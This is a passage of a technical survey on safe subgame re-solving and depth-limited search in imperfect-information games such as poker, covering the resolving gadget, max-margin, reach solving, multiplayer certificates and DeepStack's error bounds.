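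An algorithm can also be sound without being consistent if its regret is low. Suppose its total regret after $k$ matches, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, is at most $R_k$. An equilibrium strategy is a fixed strategy that would have averaged at least $u^*$, so the algorithm must average at least $u^*-R_k/k$, even if its play in a given match fits no equilibrium. Šustr and colleagues give the maximum shortfall as $R_k/2k$, but the rock-paper-scissors cycle shows that this is too small. Against an opponent who beats it every time, the cycle loses one point per match, and over complete cycles its regret is also one point per match.

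### Why chess programs can ignore this

A chess program computes each move separately and never checks that its moves belong to the same equilibrium. In games with perfect information, this is safe under one condition.

The condition rules out cases like the following one-player game. Going right wins immediately, while going left leads to a second choice, where Y wins and X loses. "Left, then Y" is an optimal plan. "Right, with X at the second choice" is also optimal, because the player never reaches the second choice. A program that takes "left" from the first plan and "X" from the second loses, even though it is locally consistent.

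A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium must remain optimal from every position, including those it never reaches, so it cannot contain X. Šustr and colleagues prove that local consistency with subgame-perfect equilibria is sufficient for soundness in perfect-information games. In these games, a position has the same value in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is its value under perfect play, and any move that one of these equilibria might make preserves that value. The program can therefore follow a different equilibrium at each move without its worst case getting worse.

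The proof does not extend to games with hidden information, where values depend on the players' strategies, as in the one-move search of rock-paper-scissors. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the value of heads for player 2 in $s_1$ depends on how often player 1 chooses heads, which depends on what player 2 would do in $s_2$. A stricter kind of equilibrium would not help. As Schmid points out, player 2 makes no decision before $s_1$ or $s_2$, so the counterexample holds under any of the competing definitions of subgame perfection for these games.

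### What soundness leaves out

A proof of soundness limits what the best possible opponent can win, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong play. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) tests determinization, an unsound search method, in the battle phase of Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game. A battle starts with about 2^101 possible hidden states, far too many for the leading sound searches, which have to list them. Rubin added determinization to a network trained to imitate the runner-up of a 2022 competition. The resulting program won 51.35% of 10,000 games against the champion, ByteRL, which does not search, while the same network without search won 26.8%.

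Rubin also trained attackers to beat each program. The attacker won about 90% of games against ByteRL, but only 62% and 69% against two versions of the searching program. Those versions knew the opponent's deck and searched less than the version that beat ByteRL. Both programs are therefore exploitable, and a better attacker might win more, so these win rates don't give an upper bound on how exploitable either program is. But they show that an unsound search can be harder to exploit in practice than a fixed policy.

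Soundness is also silent about how much a program wins from weak opponents. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) imagines an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. The equilibrium strategy goes on averaging zero, while always playing paper would win a point per game. For an opponent with a fixed strategy $\sigma_{\text{opp}}$, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the most that an equilibrium player can give up as

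$$g^*(\sigma_{\text{opp}})=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\sigma_{\text{opp}})-u^*.$$

Pursuing this gain is risky, because an opponent may play badly on purpose and then switch strategies. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule from Ganzfried and Sandholm that addresses this risk by letting a player risk only what it has already won, in expectation, beyond the equilibrium payoff. A player who follows the rule can leave equilibrium and still be sure of the game's value on average. In rock-paper-scissors the rule never allows a deviation, because equilibrium play averages zero against every opponent and so builds up nothing to risk. The rule also requires knowing an equilibrium, which is infeasible in large games.

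Li and Huang instead set a fixed budget for exploitability. Their program counts the opponent's actions and builds a cautious model of the deviations that the counts support with confidence. It then solves a game in which the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and plays freely otherwise. Before using the resulting strategy, the program computes a best response to measure its exploitability, and discards the strategy if it is over budget. An error in the model can therefore reduce the winnings but cannot push exploitability over the budget.

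In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research, setting $p=0.5$ against one strongly deviating opponent captured 46% of the possible gain and was 6% as exploitable as a full best response. The exact check must go through the whole game tree, so it works only in small games.

Ge and colleagues argue that the game's value is too strict a benchmark for large games, where every available strategy is exploitable. They require only that an adapted strategy be no more exploitable than the blueprint. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) similarly replace the game's value with the worst-case payoff of the player's own strategy.

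In an example from Ge and colleagues, the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It loses 1/4 of a point per game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Switching to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 wins 1/4 of a point per game from that opponent. Both strategies have an exploitability of 1/4, so they are equally sound.

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) call a method "safe" if it leaves a program no more exploitable than its blueprint. A safe method can therefore produce a very exploitable program if the blueprint was poor. They note that when a program refines its strategy several times in a match, safety also requires each refinement to start from the strategy the previous one produced.

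## Re-solving part of a game without losing safety

The simplest way to refine a blueprint during a match is to assume that both players have followed it so far. The program takes every history $h$ in the current public state, works out how likely the blueprint $\bar\sigma$ makes it,

$$P(h)=\frac{\pi^{\bar\sigma}(h)}{\sum_{h'}\pi^{\bar\sigma}(h')},$$

and solves the subgame as if chance had just dealt one of these histories with these probabilities. Researchers call this *unsafe* or *Bayesian* subgame solving. It often plays well but, as with GS1, nothing protects the program if the opponent has played differently.

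Kubicek and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version of Matching Pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and then player 1 chooses. Player 1 wins 1 point from player 2 if both chose heads, 2 points if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise. If player 2 chooses heads with probability $p$, player 1 earns $p$ on average from heads and $2(1-p)$ from tails, which are equal at $p=2/3$. The same calculation for player 1's choice also gives 2/3, so in equilibrium both players choose heads two thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 2/3 of a point on average.

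Suppose the blueprint is exactly this equilibrium, and player 1 re-solves before choosing. Under the belief that player 2 chose heads with probability 2/3, heads and tails both earn 2/3, so every strategy solves the subgame, including always choosing tails. But if player 1 always chooses tails, player 2 can always choose heads and lose nothing. Re-solving can therefore replace an unexploitable strategy with one of the most exploitable in the game. Moving the belief slightly doesn't help, because then the only solution is to make the same choice every time.

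### The resolving gadget

The first method with a guarantee came from Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. It needs no belief about how the opponent has played. Instead, it limits what the opponent can gain. For each information state $I$ that the opponent might be in when the subgame starts, the program needs $c(I)$, the counterfactual value of $I$ to an opponent who best-responds to the blueprint. It then solves a modified subgame, the *resolving gadget*:

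1. Chance picks a starting history with probability proportional to $\pi_{-2}(h)$, the contribution of chance and the program's own earlier play. The opponent's earlier play has no effect on this probability.
2. The opponent, who knows only $I$, either stops and takes a payoff worth $c(I)$, or continues.
3. If the opponent continues, the two players play the subgame under its normal rules.

The program keeps its own part of the solution and discards the opponent's. The choice to stop or continue represents everything the opponent could have done earlier, because it lets the opponent enter the subgame with whichever information states are most profitable.

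The safety theorem concerns the strategy $\sigma'$ that follows the gadget solution inside the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. It states that

$$\mathcal E(\sigma')\le\mathcal E(\bar\sigma),$$

where $\mathcal E$ is exploitability in the full game. The proof has two parts.

The first part shows that continuing from $I$ is never worth more than $c(I)$ against a gadget solution. The opponent gets the sum of all the $c(I)$ by always stopping. The program can hold the opponent to that sum by playing the blueprint, because $c(I)$ is the most the opponent can get from $I$ against the blueprint, so the sum is the value of the gadget game. If a solution made continuing from some $I$ worth more than $c(I)$, the opponent could continue there, stop everywhere else and get more than the value of the game, which is impossible.

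The second part works backwards from the subgame to the start of the full game. The opponent's best-response values have not risen at the start of the subgame, and they have not changed at information states that cannot lead to it. At any earlier information state, a best-responding opponent takes the action with the highest value, and each action's value is a sum over what can follow it. None of those terms has risen, so the highest value hasn't either. Repeating this step back to the first move shows that the opponent's best response earns no more than before.

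The theorem assumes exact values and an exact solution. If each stored value is too low by at most $\varepsilon_S$, the gadget solution has an error of at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the opponent has $N$ information states at the start of the subgame, then exploitability rises by at most $(N-1)\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R$.

Burch and colleagues tested this on Leduc hold'em. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, discarded its strategy for the second betting round, and re-solved that round from the stored values. The exploitability of the rebuilt strategy fell towards zero at the expected rate of $1/\sqrt T$. With an unsafe method, it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand, however long the solver ran. Making the re-solving safe added about a tenth of a percent to the running time.

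### Safe does not mean improved

In the double-tails game, suppose player 1's blueprint is to choose heads half the time. Player 2 then loses 1/2 of a point on average by choosing heads and 1 point by choosing tails. Player 2's best response is heads, so player 1 wins 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the blueprint's exploitability is 1/6.

In the gadget, stopping costs player 2 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails. If player 1 now chooses heads with probability $q$, continuing costs $q$ after heads and $2(1-q)$ after tails. Player 2 picks the cheaper option each time, so player 1 receives in total

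$$\min\!\left(\tfrac12,\,q\right)+\min\!\left(1,\,2(1-q)\right).$$

Both histories have weight 1 because neither chance nor player 1 has acted yet. The total is largest only at $q=1/2$, so the blueprint is the only solution. The equilibrium strategy, $q=2/3$, would be less exploitable, but player 2 would lose only 2/3 after tails, compared with 1 against the blueprint. The gadget therefore rules out the equilibrium strategy, even though player 2 would have had no reason to choose tails against the blueprint.

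Re-solving can leave a worse blueprint unchanged in the same way. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock. The gadget's only solution is to keep playing rock, which loses a point every game to an opponent who plays paper.

In larger games, the limits usually leave room for more than one solution. Burch and colleagues also re-solved a Leduc strategy from a coarse abstraction, which an opponent could exploit for 0.382 chips per hand. After 2,000 iterations, safe re-solving had reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29. It never settled within that range, and Burch explains that nothing in the gadget favors solutions that lower exploitability further. The unsafe method ended at 0.39. Against the original abstract strategy, which played exactly as the unsafe method assumed, the unsafe method won slightly more than the safe one,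 0.032 chips per hand to 0.028. Against a best response to the original strategy, the safe method did better by about 0.2 chips.

### CFR-D: solving a game without storing it

Burch and colleagues introduced the gadget as part of CFR-D (the D stands for decomposition), an algorithm for solving games too large for memory. CFR-D splits the game into a *trunk*, which contains the early moves, and the subgames that follow it. In each iteration, it takes both players' current trunk strategies and solves the subgames one at a time. It uses each subgame's counterfactual values to update the regrets in the trunk, as in ordinary CFR, and then deletes the subgame's strategy.

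At the end, only the average trunk strategy and the average counterfactual values at the start of each subgame remain. During a match, the program looks up its moves in the trunk. When play enters a subgame, it builds the gadget from the stored values and re-solves the subgame.

Solving the subgame in the ordinary way at that point could return a strategy that belongs to no equilibrium of the full game, as in the double-tails game. The stored values rule out such strategies.

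A player's average regret after $T$ iterations is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_{TR}|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}+N_S\,\varepsilon_S,$$

where $|\mathcal I_{TR}|$ is the number of information states in the trunk, $N_S$ is the number at the starts of subgames, and $\varepsilon_S$ is the error in solving each subgame. The first term is the usual CFR bound applied to the trunk alone. The second doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, so a more accurate result also needs more accurate subgame solutions. The solutions must also be optimal at information states that the current trunk strategy never reaches, because the trunk update uses their counterfactual values too. CFR takes care of this automatically, while a linear program may need an extra best-response pass.

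For limit hold'em, Burch describes a split after the second betting round, which leaves 142,155 subgames. The trunk, the stored values and the working memory for one subgame together take a little over 15 gigabytes, compared with 262 terabytes for solving the whole game at once. However, the split makes solving slower. An error of ε needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations in the trunk, and each of these needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations in every subgame, so the total work grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Burch and colleagues judged this too slow for limit hold'em, but Schmid counts decomposition and safe re-solving among the core components of many later search programs.

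### Maximizing the margin

If the gadget can return the blueprint unchanged, an obvious remedy is to ask for an improvement. Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, define the *subgame margin* at $I$ as the amount by which the opponent's best-response value falls below $c(I)$. The resolving gadget only keeps every margin from going negative. Their *max-margin* method makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

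$$\max_{\sigma^S}\ \min_I\ \big[c(I)-v_2^{BR}(I;\sigma^S)\big].$$

Its gadget first subtracts $c(I)$ from the opponent's payoffs, so that they measure gains over the blueprint. The opponent then chooses which information state to start in and cannot stop instead. The opponent starts where the program's improvement, or margin, is smallest, so the program has to raise the minimum margin. If every best response reaches the subgame through information states with positive margins, exploitability must fall.

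Kubíček and colleagues compare the two gadgets in another version of Matching Pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point for a match and nothing for a mismatch, but can also forfeit and lose a point. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads and tails equally often and wins 1/2 on average. The blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads otherwise. It earns an average of 0 if player 2 chose heads and −1/2 if player 2 chose tails, so its exploitability is 1.

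The resolving gadget permits any strategy that earns at least 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails, including the blueprint with its forfeits. Max-margin never forfeits, and if player 1 chooses heads with probability $q$, the improvement is $q$ against heads and $(1-q)+\tfrac12$ against tails. The smaller of the two is largest at $q=3/4$, where both equal 3/4. Exploitability drops from 1 to 1/4.

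In the double-tails game, though, max-margin is no better than the resolving gadget. Any change from $q=1/2$ makes one margin negative, so max-margin also returns the blueprint.

### Credit for the opponent's mistakes

Both gadgets protect the program equally at all of the opponent's information states, even those a sensible opponent would avoid. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, relax this with *reach subgame solving*. If the opponent could have earned more by taking another action earlier, the difference is a *gift* to the program. The program can safely give back up to that amount inside the subgame, because the opponent still gains nothing overall by going there. Reach solving therefore adds the gifts along the path to $I$ to the opponent's alternative payoff $c(I)$, then applies either gadget.

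In the double-tails game with the 50/50 blueprint, player 2 loses $\tfrac12$ more by choosing tails than by choosing heads. Because of this gift, player 1 needs only $\tfrac12$ against tails instead of 1. The max-margin method then sets $q-\tfrac12$ equal to $2(1-q)-\tfrac12$, which gives the equilibrium, $q=2/3$.

The program must not use the same gift twice. In one of Brown and Sandholm's examples, the opponent can sell a coin for 0.50 dollars or play on for an expected 0, so playing on is a gift of 0.50. If the opponent plays on, a public chance event leads to one of two identical subgames. If the program re-solved only one of them, it could concede a full dollar there, since play reaches it half the time. But the same reasoning would lead the program to concede a dollar in the other subgame too, and playing on would then be better for the opponent than selling. The program can prevent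 this by conceding at most 0.50 in each subgame.

A gift can also disappear when the program re-solves other parts of the game, because the action the opponent passed up may then be worth less. Safety only requires that gifts be no larger than they were against the blueprint. To also guarantee a reduction in exploitability, Brown and Sandholm count only passed-up actions that end the game immediately, because the values of those actions cannot change. The double-tails game has no gifts under this cautious rule.

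They measured the methods on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em with two betting rounds. The blueprints came from abstractions that sorted about 1.3 million information states per betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. The figures show exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand:

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
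| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Resolving gadget with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| The same, with gifts and random alternative payoffs | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did very well with the two weaker blueprints but made the best one almost ten times more exploitable. The safe methods improved all three, but with a poor blueprint they missed most of the possible improvement. Gifts helped only a little, partly because the safe rule spreads each gift across all 1,755 different deals of the shared cards that can follow the first round.

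The methods in the last two rows replace $c(I)$ with an estimate of what the opponent would get if *both* players played well. They are no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm prove that max-margin solving with such estimates is at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best strategy available by changing only the subgames, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimates. Giving up the first guarantee for the second can be worthwhile because even a crude abstraction may predict values well. For example, one abstraction with 0.02% of the game's size produced a strategy for the first player that an opponent could beat by 112, but its estimate of the second player's equilibrium winnings was 35, close to the true figure of about 37.

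Estimates have errors, so fitting them too closely is a mistake. Suppose the opponent's estimated values at two information states are 1 and 10. Under strict limits, the program would choose a strategy that lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99 over one that gives 1.01 and 0, although the second is almost certainly better. Making the alternative payoffs random, with a spread that reflects the likely error, lets the program accept a small increase at one state in return for a large decrease at another.

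Subgame solving also handles bets that the blueprint's abstraction left out. The older method treated such a bet as the nearest one in the abstraction. In a test where only one player's abstraction lacked a particular bet size, that player could be exploited for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand under the older method. Solving a new subgame after each such bet, using max-margin with gifts and estimated values, cut this to 119.

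### Choosing among the solutions of one gadget

In the forfeit game, all solutions of the resolving gadget are equally good in the gadget itself, but in the full game their exploitability ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for the blueprint. Which solution the program finds depends on the solver. Kubíček and colleagues study this in their January 2026 paper.

The differences arise because the opponent can stop. If stopping is at least as good for the opponent as continuing at every information state, the opponent never has to enter the subgame, and player 1's strategy there doesn't affect the result. Player 1 can then plan to forfeit half the time without doing worse. In the real game, however, the opponent may well be in the subgame already, in which case player 1 will actually forfeit.

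To fix this, Kubíček and colleagues make the opponent take each of the gadget's added actions with probability at least $\varepsilon$ times a chosen *prior*, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero. The solutions that remain in the limit are *gadget game sequential equilibria*. They still solve the original gadget, so the safety theorem applies, but they must also be sensible once the opponent has continued. The idea comes from older refinements of Nash equilibrium, in which players make small mistakes at every decision, but here the mistakes are needed only at the added decisions, which makes the computation easier. For any solution of the gadget, some refined solution does at least as well for the program at every information state where the opponent might start.

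In the forfeit game with equal priors on heads and tails, the refinement eliminates forfeiting because forfeiting now lowers player 1's payoff. It does not determine how often to choose heads, so exploitability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the blueprint's probabilities that the opponent reaches each information state as the prior. Unsafe solving relies on the same probabilities, but here they only help choose among strategies that are already safe. The change to CFR is small. At the added decisions, the solver mixes a little of the prior into the opponent's strategy and adjusts the regrets to match.

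They tested this on Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, using 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones for each game. The refined solutions were no more exploitable than the unrefined ones, and in some cases cut exploitability by more than half. CFR needed more iterations to reach a refined solution, but stopping early was no worse than using no prior. With the blueprint prior, the resolving gadget did about as well as unsafe solving where unsafe solving worked well. As the blueprints improved, unsafe solving got worse, but the gadget kept its guarantee.

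These results also bear on a long-standing belief that max-margin is simply better than the resolving gadget. Practical experience had already cast some doubt on this belief. The DeepStack team found that the resolving gadget did better in early experiments, and Obscuro, a program for dark chess, solves both gadgets and uses a rule of thumb to choose between them. Brown and Sandholm found that the resolving gadget did far better with estimated values. The usual explanation was that inaccurate values hurt max-margin more.

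Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin can do worse than the resolving gadget even when all values are exact. They prove that every max-margin solution is also a solution of the resolving gadget, so max-margin can only narrow the set of solutions, and it may discard the best strategies. In the forfeit game, it requires playing heads three quarters of the time, which excludes the unexploitable even split. Max-margin balances improvements over the blueprint instead of the final results, so an uneven blueprint produces an uneven solution.

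The evidence does not show that the resolving gadget is better in general. Max-margin often did better in tests without a prior, while the resolving gadget did better in Leduc hold'em when given one. In matches where the programs searched only a limited number of moves ahead, max-margin did poorly in Goofspiel and well in liar's dice, while the resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both. Choosing better among a gadget's solutions also cannot help when the gadget excludes every good strategy, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. A larger gadget that also represents the rest of the game can avoid this problem, but it needs a trained value function and grows with the length of the game.

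### More than two players

The safety theorem does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Pluribus, the program that reached superhuman play in six-player hold'em, re-solves without any guarantee. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, November 2026) proves a conditional guarantee for players who act independently. In their method, the program re-solves first and then computes a *certificate*, an upper limit on the harm the new strategy could do. If the limit is too high, the program keeps the blueprint.

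The two-player proof fails with three players because it relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, and with three players value can move between the opponents. In one of Li and Huang's examples, player $i$ switches to an action that takes a point from $j$ and gives a point to $k$, leaving $i$'s own payoff unchanged. Player $j$ could have avoided the loss by choosing differently, so the strategies are no longer in equilibrium. The problem can be detected only from $k$'s margin, which is now negative, because $j$'s best-response value has not risen above its blueprint value.

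The gadget has a second flaw when there are more than two players. Its opening probabilities reflect only chance and the program's own play, but the correct probabilities for each opponent also depend on how the other opponents have played, so they differ from opponent to opponent. Li and Huang tested the gadget in poker with 40 combinations of blueprint, subgame and weighting, and none gave every opponent a nonnegative margin.

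They measure harm by the *best-response gap*, the most that any single player can gain by deviating alone. For an update from $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ by player $i$ in subgame $S$,

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1)\le\text{Gap}(\sigma^0)+A_i^S+\varepsilon_i+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

The four added terms are:

- $A_i^S$, the *activation term*, is how much player $i$ could have gained inside the subgame against opponents who follow the blueprint.
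- $\varepsilon_i$, the *solve error*, is the part of that gain which the new strategy fails to collect.
- $M_q$, the *margin deficit*, is how much opponent $q$ can gain inside the subgame beyond what the blueprint promised, weighted by the probability of getting there.
- $\Theta$, the *structural tax*, limits how much the update can change the players' total payoff. It is zero in any constant-sum game, including poker without a house fee.

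The activation term can matter even with two players. Suppose $j$ can end a game and win a point, but the blueprint has $j$ continue to a subgame where $i$ accepts a draw instead of taking a point. When re-solving corrects $i$'s mistake, $j$ does two points worse by continuing than by ending the game, instead of one, so the gap rises from 1 to 2. The two-player theorem still holds, because $i$'s own strategy is no more exploitable than before. The gap rises because it also covers the opponents' blueprint play.

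Li and Huang tested a tighter form of the bound on three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. They called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes (the ante is the compulsory opening stake), and accepted an update if its certificate was at most 0.02:

| Game | Re-solving method | Harmful updates | Accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
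| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Gadget weighted by all players' earlier play | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget weighted by all players' earlier play | 2% | 87% |

The certificate rejected every harmful update, but also many harmless ones. With the standard gadget, the rejected harmless updates made up 30% of all updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc. Checking is much faster than solving: in six-player Kuhn poker, a typical gadget solution took 170 minutes and its certificate took 27 seconds.

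A small gap is a weaker guarantee than low exploitability in a two-player game. It means no player gains much by deviating alone, but it doesn't limit a player's losses when several opponents change their strategies together. The certificate also covers only one player's update at a time and requires best responses that run to the end of the game. According to Li and Huang, the main open problem is extending it to searches that stop earlier.

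## How a search can stop early and keep its guarantee

Safe re-solving, as described so far, starts from a blueprint for the whole game and solves each subgame to the end. Both steps take a lot of computation. Libratus, a program that beat four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017, needed millions of core hours and terabytes of memory for its blueprint. Brown and colleagues explain that its subgames always ran to the end of the hand, which made them too slow to solve during play in the first half of a hand. Libratus looked up its moves for that half in the blueprint instead.

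Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) presented DeepStack, a program that re-solves at every decision from the first move on. It looks only a few actions ahead and never keeps a strategy for the whole game.

### Continual re-solving

Between decisions, the program keeps two lists. One is its own range. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on the opponent's counterfactual value. At the start of the game the range is uniform, and the limits are the values to the opponent of being dealt each hand. When it is the program's turn, it does the following:

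1. It builds a gadget game at the current public state from the two lists and solves it. The solution covers every hand the program could hold, not just the one it has.
2. It picks an action at random, using the solution's probabilities for its actual hand.
3. It replaces the limits with the opponent's values after that action, taken from the same solution. It also multiplies each entry of its range by the probability of taking that action with that hand.
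4. It discards the strategy.

When chance deals a shared card, the program takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution and removes from its own range the hands that the card makes impossible. When the opponent acts, the program changes neither the values nor the range.

In Kuhn poker, we can verify that these lists keep successive solutions consistent. Suppose the program is player 1 with the queen, and its first solution is the equilibrium with bluffing rate α = 1/3. In this equilibrium, player 1 checks with probability 2/3 when holding the jack, 1 with the queen and 0 with the king. The program checks, so these probabilities become its range. Player 2's counterfactual values are now −1/6 with the jack, 1/9 with the queen and 7/18 with the king.

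Player 2 bets, and the program no longer has a record of which equilibrium it was following. Suppose it folds jacks and calls with the queen with probability $q$. Betting is then worth $(1-3q)/6$ to player 2 with the jack and $5/18+q/6$ with the king. The jack's limit of −1/6 requires $q\ge 2/3$, and the king's limit of 7/18 requires $q\le 2/3$. So $q$ must be 2/3, the calling rate that goes with α = 1/3. If the first solution had used α = 0, the stored values would have been different and led to a calling rate of 1/3.

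The rule for the opponent's actions works, even though a bet usually reveals something about the opponent's hand, because each limit is already the most that the opponent could get from any available action. Suppose player 2 bets with a hand that would have earned more by checking. The next solution can then concede up to the value of checking, and player 2 still gains nothing by having bet. This concession is like the gifts in reach subgame solving. The program can offer the full amount after every action because the opponent can choose only one.

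The rule also doesn't use the size of the opponent's bet, so DeepStack can re-solve with the actual pot instead of translating an unusual bet into one from a fixed set of sizes.

### Values that depend on the ranges

Continual re-solving alone is practical only near the end of a game, because each solution must cover the rest of the game. DeepStack therefore stops its search at a depth limit and uses a value function there. The function takes a public belief state, which in poker means the shared cards, the pot size and both players' ranges. It returns a counterfactual value for every hand each player might hold.

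In the one-move search of rock-paper-scissors with higher stakes, all three choices had a fixed value of 0. When the value function takes ranges as input, the values can change with player 1's strategy. If the range is "always rock", the function accounts for player 2 switching to paper and returns −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next CFR iteration moves away from rock.

Each CFR iteration changes the strategies in the lookahead, which changes the ranges at the depth limit. So in every iteration, the solver has to call the value function again for every public state there. A chess program needs only one estimate for each position where its search stops.

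A depth limit of four actions shrinks the game to be solved at the first move from about 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. That is still far too large to solve during play, so DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes. For its own next action, it usually considers folding, calling, betting half the pot, betting the pot and betting everything. Deeper in the tree, it mostly drops the half-pot bet. This leaves a game with about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

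Moravčík and colleagues measured how much small action sets reduce accuracy in 100 random situations from the last betting round. With nine bet sizes, the tree had 555,000 decision points and the total error in the values was 18 thousandths of a big blind. With only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, the tree had 61,000 decision points and the error was 26 thousandths. Replacing the pot-sized bet with one of twice the pot raised the error to 65 thousandths, so the choice of bet matters more than the number of bets.

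### Training the value networks

DeepStack has one neural network for the start of the second betting round, after three shared cards, and another for the start of the third, after a fourth card. In the first two rounds, the lookahead ends when the round ends. From the third round on, DeepStack solves to the end of the hand.

Each network has seven hidden layers of 500 units. Its inputs are the two players' ranges, with hands grouped into 1,000 buckets, and the pot size as a fraction of the players' chips. It estimates the value of each hand as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts the estimates so that one player's expected gain equals the other's expected loss.

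Moravčík and colleagues trained the third-round network first. They generated ten million random third-round situations and solved each with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, which took more than 175 core-years. They then generated one million second-round situations and solved those with DeepStack's own depth-limited search, using the third-round network to evaluate positions at the depth limit. This took the equivalent of half a year on one graphics card, with the work divided among 20 cards.

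The training ranges had to include unreasonable ones, because CFR passes through many bad strategies before it reaches a good one. To generate a range, the program split the possible hands into a weaker and a stronger half and divided the probability between them at random. It then repeated this within each half until every hand had a probability.

On situations the networks had not seen, the average error was 0.026 of the pot for the third-round network and 0.034 for the second-round network. The loss used to measure this error gives large errors less weight than squaring does. These figures may overstate the true error, because a situation can have several equilibria with different values, and a network might be accurate for one that the solver did not find.

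### The error bound

Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of depth-limited continual re-solving is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the error of the value function, $T$ is the number of CFR iterations in each re-solve, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. With accurate enough values and enough iterations, the strategy can be as close to an equilibrium as desired.

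A more detailed version shows how errors add up during a match. After $d$ re-solves, exploitability is at most

$$(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon.$$

In this version, $\varepsilon$ is the total error over all of a player's information states in a public state, compared with the closest equilibrium of the subgame. The constant $j$ is the number of subgames at the depth limit, and $k$ is the range of payoffs times the number of information states in the lookahead times the square root of the number of actions. If these values differ between re-solves, the bound uses the largest.

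The initial solution contributes $k/\sqrt T$ for stopping CFR early and $j\varepsilon$ for inaccurate values at the depth limit. Each re-solve adds the same two errors, plus up to $\varepsilon$ because the limits stored from the previous solution were slightly wrong. Since $j$ is at least 1, each re-solve adds at most $k/\sqrt T+2j\varepsilon$. After four re-solves, for example, the bound is $5k/\sqrt T+9j\varepsilon$. The bound therefore grows linearly with the number of decisions. More iterations reduce only the first term, so a poor value function limits the quality of play however long the program runs.

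The bound is numerically too loose to be useful for hold'em. For a lookahead with ten million decision points and 1,000 iterations, its first term is more than a million big blinds per hand, while a player can lose at most 200. CFR usually does far better than its worst case, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

### What the theorem does not cover

The program that played poker also departs from the conditions of the theorem in several ways:

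- Its lookahead leaves out most bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues state that this voids the guarantee.
- The theorem requires limits based on what a best-responding opponent would get. DeepStack uses the opponent's values from its own solution, in which the opponent plays slightly worse than a best response. In early tests on smaller games, this generally made strategies less exploitable, but it has no proof.
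- When DeepStack acts first in a new round, it speeds up the solver with an estimate of the opponent's range. With probability 0.9, the gadget forces the opponent to continue with a hand drawn from this estimate, which gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong. When DeepStack acts second, it uses the estimate in a safer way that always leaves the opponent the choice to stop.
- When it solves the third round, it groups similar hands together in the fourth.

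The theorem also requires a bound on the networks' error that holds for any ranges the solver might produce. The measured losses don't establish such a bound, because they are averages over random situations.

Since nobody can compute the exploitability of a no-limit hold'em strategy, Moravčík and colleagues looked for weaknesses with a method called *local best response*. An attacker is given the program's action probabilities and uses them to track the program's range. At each decision, it chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. Its average winnings give a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Three programs that relied on abstraction lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to the attacker, four times as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack, the attacker lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand in every setting they tried. A more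 sophisticated attacker might still find a weakness, so the test does not show that DeepStack is close to an equilibrium.

### The match against professionals

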